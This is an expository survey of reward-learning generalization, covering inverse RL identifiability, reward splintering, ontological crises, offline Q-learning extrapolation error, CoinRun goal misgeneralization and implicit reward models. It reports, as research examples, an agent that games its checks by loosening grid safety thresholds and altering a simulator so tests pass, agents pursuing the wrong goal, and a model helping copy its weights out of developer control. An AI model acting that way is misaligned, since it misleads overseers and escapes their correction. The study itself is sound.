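The ambiguity shrinks if the learner can watch experts who share a reward function but face different dynamics, because one reward function then has to explain all of their behavior. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much ambiguity remains, assuming that experts favor better actions but choose with some randomness. With one expert, the learner can pick any value function and find a reward function that makes the observed behavior optimal. That leaves one free number per state, or four in a greenhouse with four temperatures.

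With two experts, the learner can write a system of linear equations whose matrix $M_{12}$ contains, for each action $a$, the rows

$$\left(I - \gamma_1 T^1_a \quad I - \gamma_2 T^2_a\right)$$

Here $T^i_a$ holds the transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The system has $2|S|$ unknowns, one value per state for each expert. If the matrix has rank $2|S| - 1$, the reward is determined up to an added constant, which does not affect behavior.

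Often a learner does not need that much. It may only need a reward that works in one particular third environment, and Rolland and colleagues show that any reward compatible with the first two experts will do so exactly when

$$\text{rank}(M_{123}) = \text{rank}(M_{12}) + |S|$$

where $M_{123}$ adds the equations that a third expert would supply. A third expert brings $|S|$ new unknowns. If the rank rises by only $|S|$, the extra equations determine those unknowns and nothing else. Watching the third expert would then have taught the learner nothing new about the reward, so whatever it still doesn't know makes no difference there.

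Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid world of 400 states in which wind pushes the agent around. They prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when the state includes a variable the agent can't influence, such as this wind. In the experiment, adding experts stopped reducing the ambiguity after four experts in four wind patterns. The recovered reward was still wrong, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a wind pattern the learner had never seen.

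A more recent result puts the same division into a single bound. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates. The *identifiable subspace* of an environment contains the directions in which a change to the reward's parameters would change the expert's behavior there. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the learned reward's shortfall in a new environment $P$, compared with the best policy, is at most of order

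$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm} + g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. In the first term, $d_U$ is the number of directions that the available environments reveal between them, and $d_\star$ reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. This term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. In the second, $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much good behavior in $P$ depends on directions that none of those environments reveal, and $B_\theta$ limits the size of the reward's parameters. More demonstrations in the same environments leave the second term exactly where it was. The bound assumes that the reward is linear in features the learner already knows, so it takes part of the format for granted.

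### When the concepts come apart

These theorems all keep the list of states fixed and change only what happens between them. An agent that learns more about the world may have to change the list too. *Model splintering* occurs when a concept in a coarse model corresponds to several things in a finer one. Suppose the greenhouse controller starts with one variable, temperature, and later learns to distinguish air temperature from leaf temperature. The two were always equal in training, but in strong sunlight the air might be at 22 degrees and the leaves at 30. The straight line then gives a score of 4 if "temperature" meant the air and 8 if it meant the leaves.

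This is *reward splintering*, because both refined versions of the reward fit all of the grower's scores but disagree about a new case. A finer model does not always cause it. If air and leaf temperatures differ by only a fraction of a degree wherever the controller operates, either version will work. Most proposed remedies have the agent detect when the candidate rewards disagree, then act cautiously or ask a person which one was meant.

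An *ontological crisis* is more severe, because the objects the agent values turn out not to be part of better models of the world (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). The term comes from de Blanc (2011). *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has no obvious way to evaluate its goal.

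De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old values. A search program looks for the translation under which each model best reproduces the other's predictions. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, then discovers that there are five. The program split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells and matched the ends with the ends, which preserved the agent's goal. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four cells, the same translation would have given full value to the new second cell and about half to the middle one, and it is not clear that anyone would have meant this.

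The method works only for small models with finitely many states, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc. He also suggests reframing the problem so that a single large model has values attached to only some of its states and the agent must extend those values to the rest. In that version, an ontological crisis is the greenhouse problem again, and the new states may not resemble the old ones in any respect the agent has measured.

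Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values depend on *latent variables*, quantities in a person's model of the world that the person never observes directly. For example, people care about trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. A latent variable may not correspond to anything real, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts the person's model inherits its mistakes, but an AI that uses a better model may find nothing in it that corresponds to what the person cares about.

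Wentworth also points out that people's behavior can't reveal how much they value things they have no influence over, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet, even if they are perfect reasoners. The wind in the grid world is a formal counterpart, but there the ambiguity did no harm because the new agent could not influence the wind either. An AI that could influence those strangers' lives would be acting under new dynamics, and its actions would affect the part of the reward that human behavior did not determine.

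### Whether words escape the problem

Written values avoid some of this. "Get to C" specifies an outcome and gives no credit for passing through B, so swapping the controls does no damage. But an agent that follows the written value "Press go whenever you are in A" will stay in A forever after the swap, just as the agent that stored 4.5 did. "Get to C" helps because it describes the outcome, and a reward function of the next state that assigns 1 to C and 0 to everything else would help just as much.

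"Keep the plants healthy" also still applies when temperature is split into air and leaf temperature, because it mentions neither. An interpreter can use the finer model to work out which temperature matters to plants. But "healthy" can be split in the same way, because it covers green leaves, fast growth, good fruit and freedom from disease, which normally go together. If the controller could use a chemical that produces lush leaves and no fruit, the interpreter would have to decide which of these the grower meant. The grower can settle such a case by writing another sentence, and developers do the same on a larger scale in written specifications for language models, but this only works for cases that somebody has thought of.

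If the sentence's writer lacked the relevant concept, the interpreter has even less guidance. Wentworth mentions that genetic engineering might not fit into a premodern thinker's picture of the world. A rule from that period about the proper treatment of living things could be clear and still leave open whether editing a genome counts as harm. An interpreter would still give an answer, but it would base that answer on its own training.

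That may be acceptable if the interpreter extends values roughly as the people who wrote them would. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx describes the "value generalization problem" of predicting the rest of a person's values from a limited sample, and argues that human values have a structure that helps solve it. A grower who keeps plants warm so that they will bear fruit presumably stops wanting warmth once it kills them. An interpreter that understands the reason for a preference can predict where the preference ends, which the four scores alone do not show.

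### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

How much the undecided cases matter depends on what the agent can do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a disaster by pursuing almost any fixed, imperfect objective. The objectives they study are *consequentialist*, which means they depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. The agent maximizes a proxy reward $\hat r$, while the designer's true preferences are $r^*$.

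The argument compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot with a random, untrained policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function rearranges the world into whatever state happens to score highest, and almost none of those states would be good for people. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between these two levels. They then ask how many bits of information about $r^*$ the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold, and prove that

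$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\varepsilon)\right)$$

The first factor depends on $p$, the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If $p$ is small, the designer cannot just describe one good outcome, because it will probably turn out to be impossible. The proxy has to identify good alternatives for a very large number of contingencies. The second factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is slightly above the performance expected from maximizing an arbitrary reward function. This factor grows as good outcomes become rarer.

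The theorem needs several conditions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment well enough to find the policy with the highest proxy reward.
- Which outcomes are good is independent of which ones the agent can bring about.
- The rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.

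The last condition rules out generalization, which is the purpose of parametric and written values. Marklund and colleagues relax it in a second theorem, where outcomes fall into known groups and the agent generalizes perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The bound keeps its form, but $p$ is now the probability of reaching a group. They argue that this probability may be no larger than before if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. Independence between groups is still a strong assumption, because an interpreter that knows why a blackout is bad can infer a good deal about floods.

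The size of the bound also depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. With a threshold of 0.5, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and a $p$ of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short novel in plain text. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the second factor alone to reach a terabyte, $\varepsilon$ would have to be smaller than one in $2^{10^{13}}$. So the argument depends on whether good outcomes are that rare among the things a superintelligent agent might aim for. The bound is also only a minimum, so a proxy with that much information could still fail.

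They say the results also apply to objectives derived from a constitution. However, a constitution isn't ruled out just because it is short, since the bound concerns everything the proxy reflects about human preferences, including what the interpreter learned in pretraining, which may be a great deal. Their example is an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger most outages and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An interpreter asked whether the grid was safe might object to both changes, if it noticed them.

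Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent with a KL penalty, like the one developers use for language models, can help. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some strength of optimization do better than an uninformed policy, as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true results. The other remedy they discuss is to keep updating the objective as people see what the agent does, which drops the first condition.

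### Format against coverage

Two broad responses to this ambiguity are to choose a format that fills in the missing information correctly and to widen the training data so that less is missing.

No data set includes every situation, so something other than data must always supply part of the answer, and a good format can supply a lot of it. Rolland and colleagues demonstrate this with an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. When the reward could take any value for each state and action, data from two experts did not determine it, because the matrix used to test identifiability had rank 552 and needed rank 799. When the learner instead assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (output, remaining capital and new investment), the data determined it exactly. Skalse and Abate similarly argue that inductive bias can help. If the true reward is probably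 sparse, meaning that few things earn anything, and the learner looks for sparse rewards, it may be enough to rule out mistakes among those.

For written values, the interpreter's pretraining has the same role as the three features. According to Anthropic's "persona selection model", language models learn in pretraining to simulate a vast range of characters, and the assistant users talk to is one of them. Anthropic reports that models generalize from their training in humanlike ways. If so, a modest amount of training might select a decent character, and the model would extend that character's values to new cases much as a decent person would.

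The features may be wrong, unlike the three in the firm example, which really made up the reward. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay from March 2026, accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but objects that pretraining text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI. A model that became one would have to extrapolate, and its extrapolation need not agree with what people would conclude on reflection, because the two processes have different inductive biases. A reply to the essay notes that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no examples to follow either, which is true but gives no reason to expect the two extrapolations to agree.

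Those who favor coverage can argue from the second term in Villin and colleagues' bound, which only new environments can reduce. *How persona training could fail* gives an informal version of this argument. An actor is paid to shadow a grieving man for a week and copy everything he does, and observers can't tell them apart. Then a doctor offers to cure the man's parent for a hundred thousand dollars. The man pays at once, but the actor, who was only there for the money, refuses. Another week of ordinary grief would not have revealed this difference.

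*Broadening the training set for alignment* applies the idea to language models. It recommends training on the high-stakes decisions that people worry about while varying the irrelevant details. One such decision is whether to help a persuasive user copy the model's weights out of the developer's control. Its analogy is a network that learns to recognize forks. If the network was trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four falls in a small gap in the middle of the data, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far outside it. The essay does not claim that broader training would solve alignment. It warns that training a model to say it has one goal may fail if the rest of its training pushed it toward another.

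Experiments by Villin and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two effects. They trained each method on 100 demonstrations in random environments with 20 states, then tested it in 1,000 unseen ones. Some methods learned a reward, and others copied the expert's policy directly. The numbers are the worst shortfall multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| What the method learned | Training environments | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
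|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward | Ten, in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward | Chosen for information | 2.86 | 12.63 |

In the evenly varied set, seeing more environments cut the shortfall to a third or less, while choosing between a policy and a reward mattered much less. With only one environment, the copied policy beat the learned reward, contrary to the usual argument that rewards transfer better. In the unevenly varied set, where some environments were nearly alike and others were isolated, rotation helped only a little and choosing informative environments helped much more, so the kind of variety matters. The methods differed in more than whether they stored a policy or a reward, and the learned rewards had a separate parameter for each state and action, so the comparison does not show how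 well a well-chosen set of features could have done.

In the theorems, both responses reduce the number of directions in which the reward is still undecided, one by allowing fewer directions and the other by observing more of them. Coverage also depends on the format. For example, four tines lie between three and five only for a network that represents the number of tines, and in a table no state lies between others.

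But wider coverage can reveal that a format is wrong, while finding a format that fits all the data doesn't reveal what the data left out. The straight line fits the grower's four scores perfectly and predicts 12 at 38 degrees. With one more score, from the day the seedlings died, no straight line would fit.

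## Experiments with reward and value functions in reinforcement learning

Experiments in small simulated worlds can test the effect of format more cleanly than most experiments with language models. Researchers write the true reward, so they can check a learned reward against it, and the agents start without pretraining. Two agents can learn from the same data and differ only in how they store what they learned.

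### Rewards indexed by state, or by state and action

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a comparison of this kind. In their method, a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's moves from those of the current policy, while the policy learns to fool it. The discriminator estimates the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the expert as

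$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's own probability of taking that action and $f$ is the function that becomes the learned reward. When the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can only guess, and $f$ equals the expert's *advantage*, which is the value of taking the action minus the value of the state.

The advantage works well as a reward until the environment changes. In the earlier task with states A, B and C, the values of A and B are 0.9 and 1. For an expert that always acts optimally, "go" has an advantage of 0 in both states, and "wait" in A has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. After the controls in A are swapped, an agent that uses these advantages as rewards never leaves A, because leaving now requires "wait", which has a reward of −0.09, and no later reward makes up for it.

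Fu and Levine's group therefore split $f$ into $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$. Here $h$ accounts for any potential-based shaping, and $g$, which depends only on the state, is the reward they carry over to a new environment. They prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, its states are sufficiently connected, and the true reward also depends only on the state.

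The researchers tested this in randomly generated worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action in one particular state earned 1 and actions in all other states earned 0. A learned reward with one number per state matched the true reward, while one with a number for each state-action pair matched the advantage. The researchers then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The state reward led to optimal behavior, but the state-action reward led to behavior only slightly better than random.

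In these worlds, a format succeeded or failed depending on how it indexed the reward. But the researchers built the successful format knowing that the true reward depended only on the state. If the true reward had penalized one of the actions, a table of 16 numbers could not have represented the penalty.

The same contrast appeared in continuous control. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the researchers moved the wall after the reward was learned. The point consistently reached the goal only when trained on the state reward. The other learned rewards favored its old path, which the wall now blocked. In another task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. When trained on the state reward, the disabled ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average. Training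 on the true reward gave 315.5. With a policy copied from the healthy ant, the disabled ant scored −58.8 and did not move forward.

Leaving actions out of the reward was not enough by itself for transfer. An older adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories scored −43.4 on the disabled ant with a state reward and −44.8 with a state-action reward, though it also did badly on most tasks without any transfer. Leaving actions out can also lower performance. When Fu and colleagues tested plain imitation in an unchanged environment, a simulated running cheetah scored 891.9 with the state reward and 1,839.8 with the state-action reward.

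### Value functions learned from fixed data

A value function has an additional problem because it is trained partly on its own estimates. The update for one action uses the estimated value of the next action, which may never have occurred in the data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error* and studies them in agents that learn only from a fixed data set.

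Their main experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a standard algorithm in which one neural network, the critic, estimates values and another, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly. In one experiment, two agents trained simultaneously on the same stream of data, but only one of them controlled the robot. The passive agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the active agent stayed stable.

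Both agents had the same format, algorithm and data, so none of these explains the gap. The active agent tried the actions that its own critic overrated, and the results corrected the critic. The watching agent overrated different actions, which the data did not necessarily include.

Even when trained on a million steps of expert demonstrations, the agent failed to learn the task. It soon began to prefer actions the expert had never taken, and its value estimates rose rapidly. Training on a large, deliberately varied data set also produced unstable estimates.

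### How the maximum picks out errors

The learning rule favors optimistic extrapolation errors, even when the errors are not optimistic on average. Suppose the greenhouse controller reaches a state with ten possible actions, none of which occurs in its data. Each action's true value is 0, and the network's estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1.

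Q-learning, however, uses the highest of the ten estimates, which is too high unless all ten errors are negative. That happens once in 1,024 cases. The average error is about 1.54. It would be 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred, so the error grows with the number of unfamiliar actions.

The update then passes the error back to the action that led to this state, raising its estimated value by about 1.4 if the discount factor is 0.9. If that action was also one of ten unseen actions, each with its own error, the highest of their estimates averages 1.54 + 0.9 × 1.54, or about 2.9. Over a long chain of such states, this average approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.9) = 15.4, although every true value is 0.

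*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) traces the analysis of this bias to Thrun and Schwartz in 1993. In 2010 van Hasselt proposed *double Q-learning*, which uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to evaluate it. If the two sets have independent errors, the second estimate of the chosen action averages 0 in the example, and the bias disappears. But two networks trained on the same data may well have the same errors. If both continue the straight line from the grower's four scores, they give 40 degrees a score of 13.

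A table that starts every entry at the same number behaves differently. If the ten untried actions all have a default of −5, the highest of them is also −5, and the agent prefers any action in the data that is worth more. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that Q-learning on a fixed data set, with enough updates, finds the best policy for an imaginary world in which every untried action ends the task and gives its initial value as the reward. With a high default, the agent therefore chooses untried actions, and no new experience lowers their entries. A low default avoids this, but it also keeps the agent away from untried actions that are good.

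### What conservative methods change

Conservative methods are designed to give neural networks something like the table's low default. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed *batch-constrained Q-learning*, in which a second network learns to generate actions similar to those in the data. The agent generates several candidates, adjusts each slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This is close to imitation when there is a single candidate and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the size of the adjustments increase.

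The method also trains two value networks and gives extra weight to the lower of their two estimates. In the example with ten actions, taking the lower of two independent estimates for each action and then the maximum reduces the average error from 1.54 to about 0.67. An agent that can choose any action still overestimates values, which is why the limit on actions matters.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when values are stored in a table and the environment is deterministic, the constrained agent will do at least as well as the policy that collected the data, from any state in the data, as long as the data consist of complete trajectories. In their robot experiments, the constrained agent was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. It did much better than its demonstrator on data from an expert whose actions the researchers had replaced with random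 ones 30 percent of the time and made noisy otherwise. When the expert's actions were left unaltered, simple imitation did better than the constrained agent.

The problem also occurs in Atari games. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested learning from a fixed dataset on several of them, and existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data. A version of batch-constrained Q-learning for discrete actions did better than those algorithms.

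More recent work tries to define "similar to the data" more precisely. Suppose the grower always opened the vents further when the heater was on higher. The recorded actions then lie along a line. Turning up the heater and opening the vents together stays on that line, while turning up the heater with the vents closed leaves it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Frictional Q-Learning*, train a generator to favor changes that stay on the line and avoid those that leave it. They report stable performance, competitive with other methods, on standard simulated robots. Their analysis assumes that the generator roughly preserves the geometry of the actions, which a trained network may not do.

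Kim and Lee also restate Fujimoto and colleagues' account of tables and point out that the existing theoretical bound on extrapolation error grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. This term is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful for tasks with long horizons.

Agents that plan ahead can make a similar mistake with states instead of actions. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* studied agents that generate target states and then try to reach them. Most of these agents pursued unreachable targets as readily as reachable ones, and several kinds of agent improved significantly when they also learned to reject unreachable targets.

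Limiting an agent to familiar actions stops the policy from acting on the network's wrong scores but doesn't correct them. This works only while familiar actions are available and adequate. If a greenhouse reaches 40 degrees for the first time, its controller has no data on what anyone did at that temperature, so the model that generates "familiar" actions must also extrapolate.

### Merging states by reward or by value

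An agent can also handle an unfamiliar task by treating some states as equivalent, so that what it learns in one applies to the others. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) compares two ways to merge states. A *value-predictive* representation keeps the information needed to predict values under a particular policy, while a *reward-predictive* representation keeps what is needed to predict the rewards that would follow any sequence of actions.

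Researchers trained a value-predictive and a reward-predictive representation on a grid of 100 cells, compressed each to a size of 50, and reused them unchanged in a second grid with different transitions and rewards. In a version with hand-built groupings, the value-predictive representation merged two corners at opposite ends of the grid because they had similar values in the first task. The second task required different actions in those corners, so no policy that treated them alike could be optimal, and the agent did not finish within 5,000 steps. The reward-predictive representation merged neighboring cells, roughly preserving the agent's location, and the agent solved the second task quickly.

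Learned versions of the representations gave the same result. With the reward-predictive representation, the agent often found a near-optimal route of at most 22 steps, and it needed less data than an agent that built a separate table for the new task. With the value-predictive representation, it almost always failed to find such a route. Every run that took more than 22 steps also reached the 5,000-step limit.

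Lehnert and Littman tested reward-predictive and value-predictive representations on a combination lock with three dials of five digits each. During training, the right dial spun at random and had no effect on reward, so the reward-predictive representation left it out, reducing 125 states to 25. The researchers then changed the winning combination and reversed the direction of the left dial. An agent using the reward-predictive representation learned the new lock almost as fast as one with a hand-coded rule to ignore the right dial. An agent using the value-predictive representation learned more slowly than one using no compression.

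But in another lock, the middle dial spun at random and the right dial mattered. An agent whose representation discards the right dial cannot distinguish winning combinations from losing ones in that lock. Predicting rewards under every action sequence protects an agent against many changes to the task, but only if the distinctions that matter in the new task already mattered in training.

### Fewer abstract states for larger tasks

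Merging more states sometimes helps an agent handle a bigger task. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies a version of the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves on an infinite grid and cannot see its position. After each move it learns only whether it got closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold").

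The experiments used tables that matched an agent's recent history to the best action. The tables covered every situation that could arise from starting points within three steps of the goal. In testing, the agent started 50 steps away and acted at random whenever its history was missing from the table.

Tables that used the last four moves and signals did best. With only one or two, the history contained too little information about the goal's direction. With more than four, the agent made more mistakes, almost all of them when its history was missing from the table, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with length. Each step combines one of four moves with one of two signals, so there are up to 64 histories of two steps, 4,096 of four and 262,144 of six. Longer histories also identify the agent's position more precisely, which doesn't help far from the goal if the training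 positions were all near it.

Mustakim and Lehnert describe this as a U-shaped trade-off. Too few abstract states prevent an agent from representing the right policy, and too many leave it in states it has never visited. If training lasts $T$ steps and there are $n$ abstract states, the expected share of test visits that fall in unvisited states is

$$\frac{n-1}{T+n-1}$$

For 100 training steps, that is 9 percent with 11 abstract states and 50 percent with 101. The formula assumes that the frequencies of visits in training and testing are unrelated and drawn uniformly at random, which is unlikely in real tasks. The other half of the U has weaker theoretical support and rests mainly on the experiment, because the paper's bound on errors in predicted transitions does not shrink as the number of abstract states grows.

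Even a small table has to be trained on the right cases. In another task, a sign at the start shows whether the goal is to the left or the right. An agent that remembers only the sign can reach the goal from any distance, while one that stores its full history soon behaves randomly on longer routes. But if every training run starts on the same side of the goal, even the agent that remembers only the sign never learns what the other sign means.

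### The wrong goal in CoinRun

All of these failures involve a learned score or a learned grouping of states. Earlier experiments with the game CoinRun showed that an agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original game, in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles and the only reward comes from a coin at the far end.

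Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a game with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they then placed the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward was for.

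The agents missed the coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they did not ignore it completely. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The most relevant result for stored values came from comparing the critic with the actor. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed them would have stayed there. Instead, all 114 times the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The policy and the value function had learned from the same experience but generalized differently, so anyone predicting the agent's behavior from the value function would have been wrong.

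Another test separated two features that had always occurred together in training. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. The training data did not favor color over shape, so the preference must have come from the network, the learning algorithm or the way the images presented the two features.

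Later work mostly varied the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. That much variety is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a corner region of a maze, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

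*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any reward information there, and reports that it generalized correctly to the coin. Unlike the agents of Langosco and colleagues, it had seen levels where the two goals differ.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the danger in general terms, using the share of situations that distinguish the true goal from a substitute. This share is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in deployment, and the danger is greatest when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1. Placing coins randomly in 2 percent of levels raised $\alpha$ from about 0 to at most 0.02, which was enough to change what most agents pursued.

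### From toy worlds to larger systems

Langosco and colleagues wanted to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that was merely confused. In a small grid, they could list every square that might be a goal and calculate exactly the probability that a path came from a goal-seeking agent rather than an arbitrary fixed policy. This probability was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.0674 for a path from an agent that got stuck. In a large environment, the calculation becomes intractable, and there is no obvious list of possible goals.

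Toy worlds are less informative about how often a format will fail in practice, because researchers choose changes that separate a particular pair of goals or representations. The successful formats also depended heavily on researchers already knowing the answer. Fu and colleagues knew that the true reward ignored actions, and Mustakim and Lehnert themselves chose the histories and left open how an agent would learn which states to merge.

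The lack of pretraining makes the comparisons clean, but it also limits how far the results generalize. A CoinRun agent's training gave it no evidence that people care more about coins than about walls. A reward model built from a language model was pretrained on a lot of text about both, so it might learn the intended goal even if fewer than 2 percent of its training examples distinguish that goal from others, or it might need more if its pretraining favors a different goal.

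## Tests of reward models on unfamiliar text

Reward models in different formats usually also differ in their base model and training data. For one pair of formats, though, developers can build both models from the same language model and train them on the same data with the same objective, so the two differ only in how they read a score out of the network.

### Two ways to read out a reward

An *explicit reward model* takes the hidden representation $h(x,y)$, a long list of numbers that the network computes from a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and multiplies it by a list of learned weights $u$ called a linear head:

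$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

An *implicit reward model* has no head. It scores a response by how much more probable the response has become since training began:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy of it from before training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, produces an implicit reward model as a by-product.

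In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that implicit models fit their training data but generalized less well than explicit ones. Across five kinds of unfamiliar data, the implicit models' accuracy was 3 percent lower on average and 7 percent lower at worst. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause while holding the data, training objective and base model fixed, so theirs is about the cleanest test of format available for language models.

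Both kinds of model learn from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, by minimizing $-\ln \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$. In this expression $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose that training changes only the head of the explicit model and leaves the representations alone. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then adds $\eta g\,(h^+ - h^-)$ to the weights, where $g = \sigma(r^- - r^+)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. The score of any other response, with representation $\bar h$, therefore changes by

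$$\Delta r = \eta g\; \bar h \cdot (h^+ - h^-)$$

For example, suppose the preferred response has the representation $h^+ = (1,0)$ and the rejected one has $h^- = (0,1)$, so their difference is $(1,-1)$. If the network represents a paraphrase of the preferred response as $(0.9, 0.1)$, the paraphrase's score rises by $(0.9 - 0.1)\,\eta g = 0.8\,\eta g$. This is 80 percent of the preferred response's own increase of $\eta g$, even if the two share no words. If the network had represented the paraphrase as $(0.5, 0.5)$, the paraphrase's score would not have changed.

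### Why the implicit model depends on shared words

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To calculate the probability of the next token, it combines its representation of the text so far with a separate list of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If the representations stay fixed, training on "yes" changes the weights for "yes" but not those for "sure".

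Suppose the model answers a question with "yes" half the time, "no" and "sure" 20 percent of the time each, and "nope" 10 percent of the time. A small training step on a preference for "yes" over "no" raises the raw score of "yes" by a small amount $c$ and lowers that of "no" by $c$. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, the log-probability of every token then falls by $(0.5 - 0.2)c = 0.3c$. In total, "yes" gains $0.7c$ and "no" loses $1.3c$, while "sure" and "nope" lose $0.3c$ each. The reward for "sure" falls exactly as much as the reward for "nope", even though "sure" means the same as "yes".

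For longer responses, the change in reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the training response and one from the new response. When the two tokens are identical and appear in similar contexts, their rewards move in the same direction. When they are different words that could easily replace each other, their rewards tend to move in opposite directions, so the implicit model can penalize a good answer for using synonyms.

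Razin and colleagues prove this, assuming that the representations stay fixed, every training response is a single token, and both models can fit the training data perfectly. With a small enough learning rate, both will fit it. But on pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50 percent throughout training. The two rewards start equal and always change by the same amount, as with "sure" and "nope", and a tie counts as half right. In this respect the implicit model behaves like a table with one row per token.

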